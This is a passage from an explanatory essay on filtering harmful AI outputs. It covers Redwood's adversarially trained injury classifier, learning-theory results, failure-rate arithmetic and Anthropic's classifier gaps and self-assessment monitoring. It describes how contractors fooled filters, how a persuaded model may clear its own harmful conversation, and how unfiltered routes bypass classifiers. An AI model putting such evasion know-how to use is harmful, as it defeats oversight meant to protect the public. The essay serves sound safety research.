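The follow-up post gives several explanations, which Ziegler calls "informed speculation". One is that the classifier was probably too small to learn much from about 6,000 difficult examples. When the team moved the threshold to 50%, so that the filter rejected only passages scored as more likely than not to contain an injury, it accepted over 99% of a held-out set of the edited passages, although people had labelled 79% of similar passages in the training data as injuries. At the strict threshold, the filter rejected nearly all the held-out injuries of this kind. Training had raised their scores from near zero to a level still well below 50%, which suggests that the classifier had become more sensitive to such passages without learning to recognise the injuries in them.

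Many of the examples were also poor training material. Redwood had told its contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, and the easiest way to do that is to write an injury that barely counts as one. In a typical example, one character remarks that another "made it look so damned easy yesterday", which implies that somebody's throat was cut the day before. The classifier saw many passages like this and few like the exploding eyes, which helps explain why blatant failures survived. Ziegler thought the team should have rewarded contractors for the most obvious injuries they could get past the filter.

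The team also retrained too rarely. They updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the editing software, so contractors could keep using any trick that worked. With smaller batches and more frequent retraining, the classifier might have quickly learned to resist each trick, and the contractors would have had to find new ones. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of the contractors' passages. If so, the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes overstates the gain, because a different kind of attack might have been as easy as before.

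The last explanation is that a classifier could fail at the task just by not understanding the story. In one of Alexander's examples, Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the continuation is "Unfortunately, the timer ran out." A reader has to combine two sentences to see the injury, and the classifier didn't do this. A larger model might, but Redwood would have learned little about alignment from that, since the team was mainly worried about AI systems that understand the harm they do.

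Ziegler proposed changing the task so that only a capable model could fail. The rule would cover only injuries that the continuation describes vividly, and the team would train the generator itself to avoid them. A model too weak to describe an injury would pass almost automatically. A model that failed would have shown that it knew how to describe one, so it should also be able to learn not to. The new task would match the danger better, but it would also be easier, because indirect injuries would no longer count.

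Redwood didn't run the improved version. When asked why in the comments, Ziegler said that it would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler problems. The team moved to tasks where a program can recognise a failure instantly. Alexander mentions one candidate, checking whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing bracket.

### No free lunch for finding mistakes

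Because people are slow and expensive attackers, developers might want a program to look for the misses instead. *Redwood Research's current project* points out that any program that could pick out likely misses could also become part of the filter. Developers would then need another way to find the remaining misses. Shlegeris calls this "kind of a no-free-lunch theorem", though it is an informal argument, not a proof.

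He allows one exception. If the filter accepts only passages that the classifier rates at least 99% likely to be safe, and these ratings are accurate, a passage rated 99.1% safe is nine times as likely to be harmful as one rated 99.9%. Labellers will therefore find more errors if they start with passages that only just passed. Adding this method to the filter would amount to raising the threshold, which developers can already do if they accept more false alarms.

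Running several classifiers on every output may be too expensive, even if together they catch more than any one of them. Shlegeris thought that in this case the core of the problem was probably solved, because the remaining task was to train a single classifier to imitate the group.

The team met the same obstacle when they tried to train a language model to write adversarial examples. They had no automatic way to check whether a passage really contained an injury. If they had had a model that judged this better than their classifier, they would have used that model as the classifier. Instead they rewarded the language model for passages that two classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, scored very differently. Often the disagreement was a false alarm by one classifier rather than a miss by the other. The passages also lacked variety.

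Filan objected that a trained attacker could still be useful, because people would label the passages it wrote and those labels would be new information. Ziegler agreed that he and his colleagues had somewhat overstated the point. But he still thought an attacker shouldn't be able to produce failures reliably if it starts with the same knowledge as the classifier and gets no substantial new data.

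This also explains why the human contractors succeeded. The editing software could find wording that lowered the score, but it took a contractor to judge whether the edited text still described an injury. Developers can't simply add that ability to the filter, because it is the slow human judgement that the classifier is supposed to replace.

### Larger models

A classifier with 304 million parameters was small even in 2022. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger ones to do much better, because many of the misses came from a lack of understanding. However, they thought larger models would leave them "in qualitatively the same situation", since the best models of the time still failed to understand many things that people understand. That reason has weakened as models have improved, and a current model would be much less likely to miss what happened to Jackie's legs. The experiment offers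 no direct evidence about how long a contractor would need to fool a current model.

A small test in the comments on the follow-up post shows why that is a separate question. Quintin Pope gave the passage about the exploding eyes to GPT-3, a model hundreds of times larger than Redwood's classifier. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the passage contained violence or injury, but was reliably correct when Pope had it go through the passage one sentence at a time. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the passage to fool Redwood's classifier in particular. He thought the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools. Pope thought such an attack would be interesting to try but had not done it.

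Ziegler took the results as evidence that robustness doesn't come "easily", by which he meant to a project that makes lots of mistakes. He thought they were little evidence about what a better-run project could achieve on a more tractable task. This seems right for the attempt to stop attackers altogether, since any of the flaws he lists might explain the failure.

Larger models also make failure harder to define, a problem the injury project largely avoided. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that older models did narrow tasks, such as sorting images into a fixed set of classes, where researchers could state exactly what counted as a failure. General-purpose language models produce free-form text on any subject, so even defining safety becomes harder. Redwood could settle most disputes over a supposed miss by having two or three people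 read four sentences and say whether somebody got hurt, but it would take much more than that to settle whether a long answer about virology gives a reader dangerous help.

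## Is avoiding harm harder than recognising it?

Redwood relied on a classifier because recognising an injury seemed easier than writing stories that never contain one. Learning theorists have used simple mathematical models of a generator to study how the two abilities are related, and the answer depends on their assumptions. Under some, a generator can't avoid errors unless it can also recognise them, while under others, a learner can avoid errors without working out exactly what counts as one. Most of this work concerns false or invalid text, and some of it doesn't apply to harmful text.

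### Using a generator as a classifier

A language model assigns a probability to every string, so it can serve as a crude classifier that accepts strings above a probability threshold and rejects the rest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to relate how often a model writes errors to how often it misjudges them. Their result is about base models, which have been trained to imitate a large body of text but not trained further to be helpful or safe.

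Suppose every plausible string is either valid or an error. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. For any base model whose training text contains no errors,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors. If "error" means "harmful output", this is the base rate.
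- err_iiv is the share of strings that the model misclassifies in a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The model accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. It is the difference between how often the model writes a string that it would accept in the test and how often such a string occurs in the training text.

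The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. When the model misclassifies an error as valid, it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, but the string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose that false alarms, the valid strings the model rejects, make up 30% of the training text and so 15% of the test. The model writes strings it would reject about as often as they occur in the training text, to within δ, so it writes them about 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid strings and the model gives each one it rejects a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of that 30% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the false alarms' 15% share of the test.

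Kalai and colleagues' main example is birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. If the model misclassifies 20% of the test strings and δ is 0.01, then its generation error rate, err, is at least 0.4 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 0.387.

The bound can be almost exact. A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid strings incorrectly, which makes err_iiv 0.5, while δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 99.725%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

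Birthdays are hard for a model because no pattern connects a name to a date, so it can only guess the ones it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Harm usually has more of a pattern, so a model can often recognise cases it has never seen. But some harmful errors are more like birthdays, such as a claim that two drugs are safe together when only one page in the training text warns against combining them.

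### Why the bound says less about harm

The inequality implies that a base model with few errors must also be a fairly good classifier if |V|/|E| and δ are small, but not that a good classifier makes few errors. Suppose there are a million possible errors and the model gives each one a probability of one in ten million. If every valid string has a probability above one in a million, the model classifies perfectly using that threshold. But it still writes errors 10% of the time, because their probabilities add up. A filter with the same threshold would block them all, so in this case recognising errors is easier than avoiding them.

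Filtering real outputs is harder than the Is-It-Valid test, where the errors are uniformly random. A generator makes some errors more often than others, and an attacker chooses the ones most likely to pass. A low error rate on the test (err_iiv) is therefore weak evidence that a filter will catch either kind of error.

The bound also depends on errors greatly outnumbering valid strings, as they do with birthdays. Harmful strings are probably the minority, since most plausible ways to continue most conversations are harmless. If nine plausible strings in ten are harmless, |V|/|E| is 9, and the right-hand side is negative however badly the model classifies. The bound is then uninformative, because an error rate can't be negative anyway. The result therefore applies to harm mainly where nearly every plausible answer is dangerous, as when someone asks for the dose of a strong drug for a newborn.

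Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text to show that errors arise even then. They expect higher error rates with flawed text. The explanation is different for harm, because text from the web contains threats, scams and instructions for violence. A base model that imitated this text perfectly would produce them as often as they appear on the web, even if it could recognise every one.

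The remaining assumption is that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, and pretraining tends to produce it. If the model wrote the strings above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its fit to the training text, and training would normally make that adjustment. Later training optimises for other goals and can undo this calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is meant to differ from its pretraining text, so δ may be large, in which case the bound no longer rules out a low error rate.

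Refusing, or saying "I don't know", is the simplest way around the result. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Because this program never makes anything up, they conclude that such errors are "inevitable only for base models".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a similar lower bound on the error rate, without assuming calibration, for models that can't abstain when each question has exactly one valid answer. Its example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart and is wrong at least half the time if they are equally common.

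### Staying in the safe part

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game between a learner and an adversary that involves no probabilities. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each of which is a set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, as the set of valid strings, then reveals the strings in K one at a time. It can choose any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner never sees an invalid string, and nobody tells it whether its answers are right.

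In identification, the learner must choose after each new string which candidate is K. In generation, it must produce a string in K that it hasn't seen. It succeeds at either task "in the limit" if every answer it gives after some finite number of steps is correct.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how different the tasks are. Let the strings be whole numbers. The candidates are "everything from 0 up", "everything from −1 up", "everything from −2 up" and so on, plus "all whole numbers". The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the adversary keeps revealing numbers from that candidate, so it is the correct answer and the learner never names it. If the learner makes every guess,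 the adversary eventually reveals every whole number, so the correct answer is "all whole numbers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

Generation is easy in the same game. The learner names a positive number larger than any it has seen, and that number is valid whichever candidate is K. The learner never names an invalid number this way, though it may never know whether −1,000 is valid.

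Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification from valid examples alone is impossible in general, and Dana Angluin later worked out the exact conditions that make it possible, which are rarely met. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every list of candidates, provided that each candidate is infinite and the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. Their method discards candidates that the examples contradict. It then looks for remaining candidates that lie inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list, and generates from the one it finds furthest down the list. Because the candidates are infinite, it compares them on a finite stretch of strings that it can extend. After some finite time, the candidate it chooses is always the true set K or a part of it.

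Avoiding errors is therefore easier in one sense than recognising them, because the learner doesn't have to judge doubtful strings if it can find enough others that are certainly valid.

The learner gives up breadth, meaning how much of K it can produce. In the number game it never produces a negative number, even if all of them are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their general method may keep retreating into ever "thinner" parts of K. In filter terms, it eventually becomes sound but may be far from permissive. They left open whether some other method could avoid this. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied a large class of generators that includes those predicting one token at a time. They showed that for most collections of candidates, no generator in that class can have its outputs converge on all the unseen valid strings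 and no invalid ones.

The Redwood story filter benefited from the same freedom to choose what to output, but a chatbot has to answer the question it is asked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to cover the case where the adversary also supplies a prompt that the learner must complete, so having to respond to requests doesn't by itself make the method fail. But the learner may still give only a narrow range of answers to each prompt, and the valid answer that the user needs may not be among them.

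### When a valid answer can also be harmful

In the game so far, an output is wrong only if it is outside K. A safety rule also forbids some outputs in K, such as a clear and accurate answer about making a nerve agent. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second hidden set, H, of harmful strings, which can overlap with K. The adversary reveals strings from both sets, labelling each with the set it comes from, and the learner must produce new strings that are in K but not in H. If there are no safe strings, or only finitely many, the learner must eventually report that it has nothing safe to say.

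The paper proves that a learner can't, in general, identify the set of safe strings. It also argues that generating safe strings is at least as hard as ordinary identification, because a safe generator could help a learner identify K, the set the adversary's examples come from. Identification is hard largely because no example ever contradicts a candidate that is too big. In the number game, for instance, "all whole numbers" fits whatever the adversary reveals. A learner could use a safe generator to compare two candidates by treating the first as valid and the second as harmful. If the generator reported that nothing was safe, the first would lie inside the second. The learner could then sort its candidates by size and guess the smallest that fits the examples.

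This argument seems to have a gap when the list is infinite. In the number game, even a learner that could compare any two candidates perfectly would fail if K were all the whole numbers, because at every step some smaller candidate would still fit. However, a variant of the game shows that safe generation is still impossible in general. Let every whole number be valid, and let the harmful ones be either everything from some unknown point up or all of them. The adversary marks 0, 1, 2 and so on as harmful. Those might be the only harmful numbers, so the learner must eventually offer a negative one, say −5. The adversary then marks −1 to −5 as harmful and waits for the next offer. If the learner stops making offers for good, it is wrong because many safe numbers remain. If it never stops, every number turns out to be harmful, and it should have reported that nothing was safe.

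The learner fails here because it has to know when to stop. If any output were acceptable once nothing safe remained, it could always output a number below the lowest one marked as harmful. But that concession isn't enough in some games. Suppose that, one after another, red numbers turn out to be harmful and blue numbers valid. If this pattern ends at some point, only the remaining red numbers provide an unlimited supply of safe outputs. If it never ends, every red number is harmful and only the blue ones are safe. The learner can never tell which case it is in.

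Anastasopoulos and colleagues also find that safe generation always works if infinitely many safe strings remain, whichever candidates turn out to be K and H. The learner can then choose a small K and a large H from the candidates that fit, and produce a string that is in the small K but not in the large H. This condition is a mathematical version of the third premise in the 2021 argument, that enough harmless outputs remain. Without it, this cautious method can fail, because the small K may lie entirely inside the large H even when safe strings exist.

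They conclude that, in practice, a very broad definition of harm can make the task intractable, whereas a narrow one may leave it achievable, for instance if only finitely many valid strings are harmful. This supports Ziegler's later view that Redwood should have defined the true catastrophe narrowly. It is a weaker argument against a broad safety margin, which causes no problem in this model as long as plenty of safe outputs lie outside it. The general impossibility also doesn't make every rule hard to follow. They point out that H might be just the strings containing the word "bomb", which a generator could easily avoid.

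### What examples of harm can teach

The learner still fails when given examples of harm, which may seem surprising because Gold had shown that negative examples (strings labelled as outside the target set K) make identification possible. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found that negative examples also make detection possible. Their detector has to decide whether a generator ever produces a string outside K, and it can ask whether any given string is among the generator's possible outputs. If K is the even numbers, the detector should accept a generator of multiples of 4 but reject a generator of multiples of 3.

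When the detector sees only valid strings, Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly the same collections as identification, which are very few. In the number game above, no detector can always succeed, because no learner can always identify K. But if the adversary has to go through every possible string and label each one as inside or outside K, detection works for every list of candidates. Each time a string arrives with the label "outside", the detector checks whether the generator could produce it. If so, the detector reports that the generator has failed. Until it finds such a string, it says that the generator is fine. Any bad output will eventually appear with that label, so after some finite time the detector's verdict is right.

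The learner in the safe generation game has weaker information in two respects. Its negative examples may be incomplete, because strings that are neither valid nor harmful never appear. Its positive examples are provisional, because the adversary can show a string as valid and later label it harmful. Anastasopoulos and colleagues mainly blame the incomplete negatives. In the game they use for their proof, however, every string is valid and every harmful string eventually appears labelled as harmful, so the learner must fail because its positives are provisional. It sees more and more harmful strings but never gets confirmation that any string is safe.

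If the adversary had to give each string one final label, safe or unsafe, the learner could identify the safe set. It would guess the first candidate that agreed with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate mislabels some string, and the correct label for that string would eventually rule it out. Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples also make breadth possible, meaning that a generator can converge on all the valid strings and no invalid ones for any list of candidates.

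These results support training classifiers on labelled examples of harm, and they suggest that an example reviewed and found harmless may be as useful as a harmful one. A log of user complaints is like the weaker kind of data, because an output that nobody has reported may be harmless or may have gone unnoticed. Redwood's data were closer to the stronger kind, because people labelled the harmless passages too. If the developers later change the rule, as Anthropic did for biology questions, somebody has to review the harmless examples again.

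The theorems don't show that any realistic number of examples is enough. Karbasi and colleagues' detector doesn't generalise at all. It checks only whether the generator could produce strings already labelled as bad, so it passes a faulty generator until somebody labels a bad string that the generator could produce. Nobody can tell from the verdict whether that has happened yet. A clean verdict therefore means only that nobody has seen a failure yet, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "never". Real classifiers are useful because they can judge strings that nobody has labelled. They do this using regularities in harmful text, which these worst-case models leave out. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples needed, and the effect of wrong labels, as open questions.

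### What "in the limit" leaves out

A learner with a guarantee in the limit eventually stops making mistakes, but the guarantee gives no bound on when. The number of steps may depend on which set is K and on the order in which the examples arrive. *Language Generation* (2025) shows that even for simple families of sets, the number of examples needed can exceed any computable bound. For each finite list of candidate sets, however, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that there is a fixed number of distinct examples after which the learner can generate correctly forever, though that number can be enormous.

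*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) observes that most of this literature also "treats computation as free". The basic game assumes clean examples, but *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) finds that generation remains possible for every list even with infinitely many invalid examples, if they are rare enough.

The time of the last mistake also doesn't show how many came before it. A learner that makes its last mistake at step one million could have made one mistake or a million. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) count the mistakes instead. For a finite list of N candidates, their method makes at most log₂N mistakes, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most ten.

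The learner starts by giving each of the 1,024 candidates a weight of 1. At each step, it outputs the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the greatest combined weight. When the adversary reveals the next valid string, the learner drops the candidates that don't contain it and doubles the weight of any remaining candidate that didn't contain the learner's output. If that output was a mistake, K's weight doubles. The total weight never rises above 1,024, so K's weight can double at most ten times, which limits the learner to ten mistakes. For infinite lists, the number of mistakes can still grow very slowly with K's position on the list, but the learner then has to give up the best known guarantees about when the last mistake occurs.

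Ten mistakes would be an excellent record in a low-stakes setting, but when the stakes are high, even one may be too many. The learner gets no warning before its first mistake and no signal that it has made its last. Both games also let the learner make mistakes while it learns. When harm is irreversible, that is acceptable only if the learning takes place in simulation, as Christiano's plan assumed.

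Some learners never stop making mistakes but make them less and less often. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection of sets, necessarily one too large to write out as a list, for which no method can generate in the limit. But one method makes errors on a shrinking share of steps, and its total number of errors after t steps grows no faster than a multiple of √t. If the multiple were 1, there could be 1,000 errors in the first million steps, a rate of one in a thousand, and a million errors in the first trillion steps, a rate of one in a million.

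## From classifier accuracy to the number of harmful outputs that get through

A classifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide to how many harmful outputs a filter releases. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful output in 1,000 and rejects half of all harmless ones. If 99% of a generator's outputs are harmful, 99.4% of the classifier's verdicts will be correct. If only one output in 10,000 is harmful, about half of its verdicts will be correct, because nearly everything it checks is harmless and it rejects half of that. Yet far fewer harmful outputs get through in the second case.

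To work out how many harmful outputs get through, a developer needs to know the base rate p, the miss rate m, the false alarm rate f, and what the system does after a rejection.

### Refusing and resampling

If the system refuses as soon as the classifier rejects an output, the user receives something harmful only when the generator writes it and the classifier misses it. Counting each refusal as a harmless output, the failure rate is

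p·m

If the system draws again until the classifier accepts something, every request ends with an accepted output. The failure rate is then the harmful share of everything the classifier accepts:

p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The second term in the denominator is the share of drafts that are harmless and accepted. For the classifier above, with m = 0.001 and f = 0.5, the two formulas give these results:

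| Base rate | Accuracy | Failure rate if the system refuses | Failure rate if it resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.4% | 1 in 1,010 | 1 in 6 |
| 50% | 75% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |

In the top row, refusing gives a failure rate of about 0.1% and resampling about 16.5%. If the generator writes 100,000 drafts, the classifier accepts 99 of the 99,000 harmful ones and 500 of the 1,000 harmless ones. A system that refuses after one rejection uses one draft per request, so 99 of 100,000 people receive something harmful. A system that resamples until a draft is accepted uses about 167 drafts per request on average, so the same drafts serve only 599 people, and 99 of them receive something harmful.

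The classifier is equally likely to misjudge an output in both systems. If the system refuses after a rejection, the classifier has only one chance per request to make a mistake, whereas if it resamples, the classifier has another chance with each new output until it accepts one. A developer who counts only released outputs will get a failure rate of 16.5% for both systems, so a quoted rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it is per request or per released output.

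Limiting the number of drafts gives an intermediate rate. If the system gives up after ten drafts, about 1% of requests in the top row end in a harmful output. With a limit of 100 drafts, as in Redwood's story filter, about 7.5% do. Most of the other requests end in a refusal.

Resampling also makes false alarms a safety problem. If the false alarm rate rises from 50% to 90% while the miss rate stays the same, the system that refuses becomes more annoying but no more dangerous. In the system that resamples, however, the failure rate in the top row rises to about one in two, because the classifier now rejects most of the harmless drafts that would have ended the resampling.

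The effect of changing the threshold is easier to see using odds. Before filtering, the odds that an output is harmful are p/(1 − p), or 99 to 1 in the top row. Filtering multiplies these odds by m/(1 − f), which is 0.002 here, so the odds among accepted outputs are about 0.2 to 1. Lowering the threshold reduces both m, the share of harmful outputs accepted, and 1 − f, the share of harmless outputs accepted. With resampling, this makes the system safer only if m falls by a larger factor than 1 − f.

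Base rates differ from prompt to prompt, and averaging them before applying the resampling formula can hide most of the risk. Suppose 99% of prompts never lead to harm and 1% have a base rate of 99%, for an average of 0.99%. Putting that average into the formula gives a failure rate of about one in 50,000. The dangerous prompts actually fail 16.5% of the time, so the true overall rate is 1% of 16.5%, or about one in 600. Redwood weighted prompts by their acceptance rates to avoid this mistake. The refusing formula doesn't have this problem, because p·m is proportional to p.

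### Adding a second filter

One classifier with a miss rate of one in ten billion may be out of reach, but two with miss rates of one in 100,000 would seem to give the same protection. If the system rejects an output whenever either classifier rejects it, harm gets through only when both miss it. The combined miss rate is

m₁ × (the share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses)

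The second factor equals m₂, and the miss rates multiply, only if the second classifier is as good at catching the harmful outputs that the first one missed as at catching harmful outputs in general. That is a strong assumption, because outputs that one classifier misses are often hard for any classifier to catch.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of harmful outputs. If their misses are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. But suppose half of each classifier's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a language that neither saw in training, and the rest are independent. Together they then miss about one in 200. Adding more classifiers with the same blind spot would leave the rate at about one in 200, because they would all miss the 0.5% of harmful outputs that fall in it.

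Two classifiers can miss the same harmful outputs even without a blind spot. Suppose 90% of harmful outputs are blatant and neither classifier ever misses them, while each misses one in ten of the subtle 10%, for an overall miss rate of 1%. Even if their mistakes on the subtle outputs are independent, both miss 1% of that 10%, or one harmful output in 1,000, which is ten times the product of their miss rates. The combined miss rate exceeds that product whenever some harmful outputs are harder than others for both classifiers. To find the combined rate, a developer has to collect harmful outputs that got past the first classifier and run the second on those.

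The calculation changes if the second classifier checks only what the first one flags, as in the two-stage chatbot safeguards that Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes. The system then blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so harm gets through if either one misses it. If each misses 1% of harmful exchanges, the system misses about 2%. The false alarm rates, however, multiply. If the first classifier flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second blocks 0.5% of those, the system blocks only 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

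When the second classifier checks only what the first one flags, false alarms stay rare, but even a very accurate second classifier can't catch the harmful outputs the first one missed. If both classifiers check everything, they catch more harm, but either one can block a harmless answer, so with false alarm rates of 1% each they could reject up to 2% of harmless answers.

### Traffic that bypasses the filter

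So far every output has had to pass the filter. If only a share c of them do, and the rest have the same base rate, a system that refuses has a failure rate of

p × (c·m + 1 − c)

If a classifier checks 99% of harmful outputs and misses 0.1% of those it checks, about 1.1% of all harmful outputs get through. A perfect classifier with the same coverage would still let 1% through. Once the classifier is good, nearly all the remaining risk comes from outputs it never checks.

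Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a large gap of this kind. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic began using biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but that they stayed off until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models to provide training data. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. They generated around 133 million exchanges.

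The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so there were no classifier records that could have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them poorly, and Anthropic conceded that someone who wanted to misuse the models could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

To find out what had got through, Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. These counts suggest that few people tried to get dangerous help, but the review was itself a classifier with its own misses, and it came too late to block anything.

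If a filter misses 0.1% of harmful outputs, the gap of 133 million unfiltered exchanges lets through as many harmful outputs as 133 billion filtered exchanges with the same base rate. The contractors' base rate may have been higher or lower than the public's. Many contractors were trying to provoke harmful answers as part of their job, which raises the number of harmful outputs without adding much danger.

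Anthropic's main worry was that there might be other mistakes like this one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right worry and points to a second case in the same document, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with the company's Mythos Preview model. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance that they had bypassed them instead. Developers cannot find such a route by measuring a classifier's miss rate, so they have to compare the system's complete record of outputs with the list of outputs the filter checked.

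### Who decides what the classifier missed

To measure a miss rate, somebody has to identify the harmful outputs independently of the classifier. People can't read millions of conversations, so developers often use another model to identify them. The result measures how often the two models agree, which may differ a good deal from the share of harmful outputs the classifier detects.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which the system adds a short hidden instruction after Claude answers a user, asking it to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This step takes little extra computing power because the system has already stored its calculations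 for the conversation. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts it at less than 2% of the computing power needed to run the model.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false alarm rate was 1%.

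Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful and the reference model finds 900 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 702. It might also flag all of the 100 that the reference missed, or none of them, so its true detection rate is between 70.2% and 80.2%. If the reference finds only 500, the range is 39% to 89%. False alarms by the reference can make the measured rate too low, because a harmless conversation that the reference wrongly flags and self-assessment correctly clears is counted as a miss.

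There is some reason to expect the true rate to be towards the lower end of such a range. Anthropic taught Claude to assess conversations by having it imitate a stronger model's assessments, and later rewarded it partly for giving similar priority scores. Claude probably shares that model's blind spots, as 凤凰网 notes. If the reference model has them too, the harmful conversations it overlooks will never count as misses.

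O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a small separate classifier may understand less than the main model but is at least isolated from whatever prompt persuaded that model to cooperate. If a user has convinced Claude that a request is innocent, Claude may still think so when it assesses the conversation a moment later. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't bypass.

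That is a plausible mechanism, though O'Shei doesn't measure how often it happens. There is evidence that the misses don't overlap completely. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse since June 2026 that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In one case it flagged a single customer for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. But these discoveries can't show how much harm none of the methods caught.

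Anthropic uses these assessments to find abusive accounts after the fact, so they don't lower the failure rate for the conversation Claude has just finished. One reason for using them this way is the 1% false alarm rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million conversations, self-assessment correctly flags about 780 and wrongly flags about 9,990, so about 7% of its flags are right. Anthropic makes the flags more useful by grouping them by organisation each night and sending its safety staff the accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. A customer with hundreds of harmful conversations will probably be noticed even if self-assessment misses a fifth of them, unless it misses all of them for the same reason.

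Self-assessment did much worse when it was used to block answers as they appeared. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, whereas catching 78% of attacks would have reduced it to about 17%. But people who can see that the system has blocked them can keep rewording the request, so a detection rate measured on ordinary traffic poorly predicts how well the system will stop them.

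### The rule of three

The most direct way to find a failure rate is to draw outputs at random from the whole system, filter included, and have trustworthy judges label them. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest rate that could still plausibly produce a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

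(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the formula the rule of three. A test of 3,000 outputs that finds no failures supports a failure rate below one in 1,000. By the same formula, a claim of one in a million requires three million outputs, and confirming Christiano's ten nines requires 30 billion harmful ones. At ten seconds per label, one person working full time would need about four years to label the three million and roughly 40,000 years to label the 30 billion.

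Finding a few failures makes the bound looser. With one failure the upper limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. Redwood's final injury classifier missed two injuries out of 2,447, or 0.08%, but by this bound its true miss rate could have been about three times that.

Measuring the base rate and the miss rate separately and multiplying them takes about as much labeling as testing the failure rate directly, if the harmful outputs come from ordinary traffic. Suppose a developer knows that 1% of the generator's outputs are harmful and wants to show that a system that refuses has a failure rate below one in 100,000. The miss rate then has to be below one in 1,000, which takes only 3,000 harmful outputs with no misses to show. But people would have to label about 300,000 outputs from ordinary traffic to find that many harmful ones, and the rule of three requires the same number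 for a direct test. Writing the harmful examples on purpose would save nearly all of that work, but the miss rate on those examples might be quite different from the miss rate on the generator's own harmful outputs.

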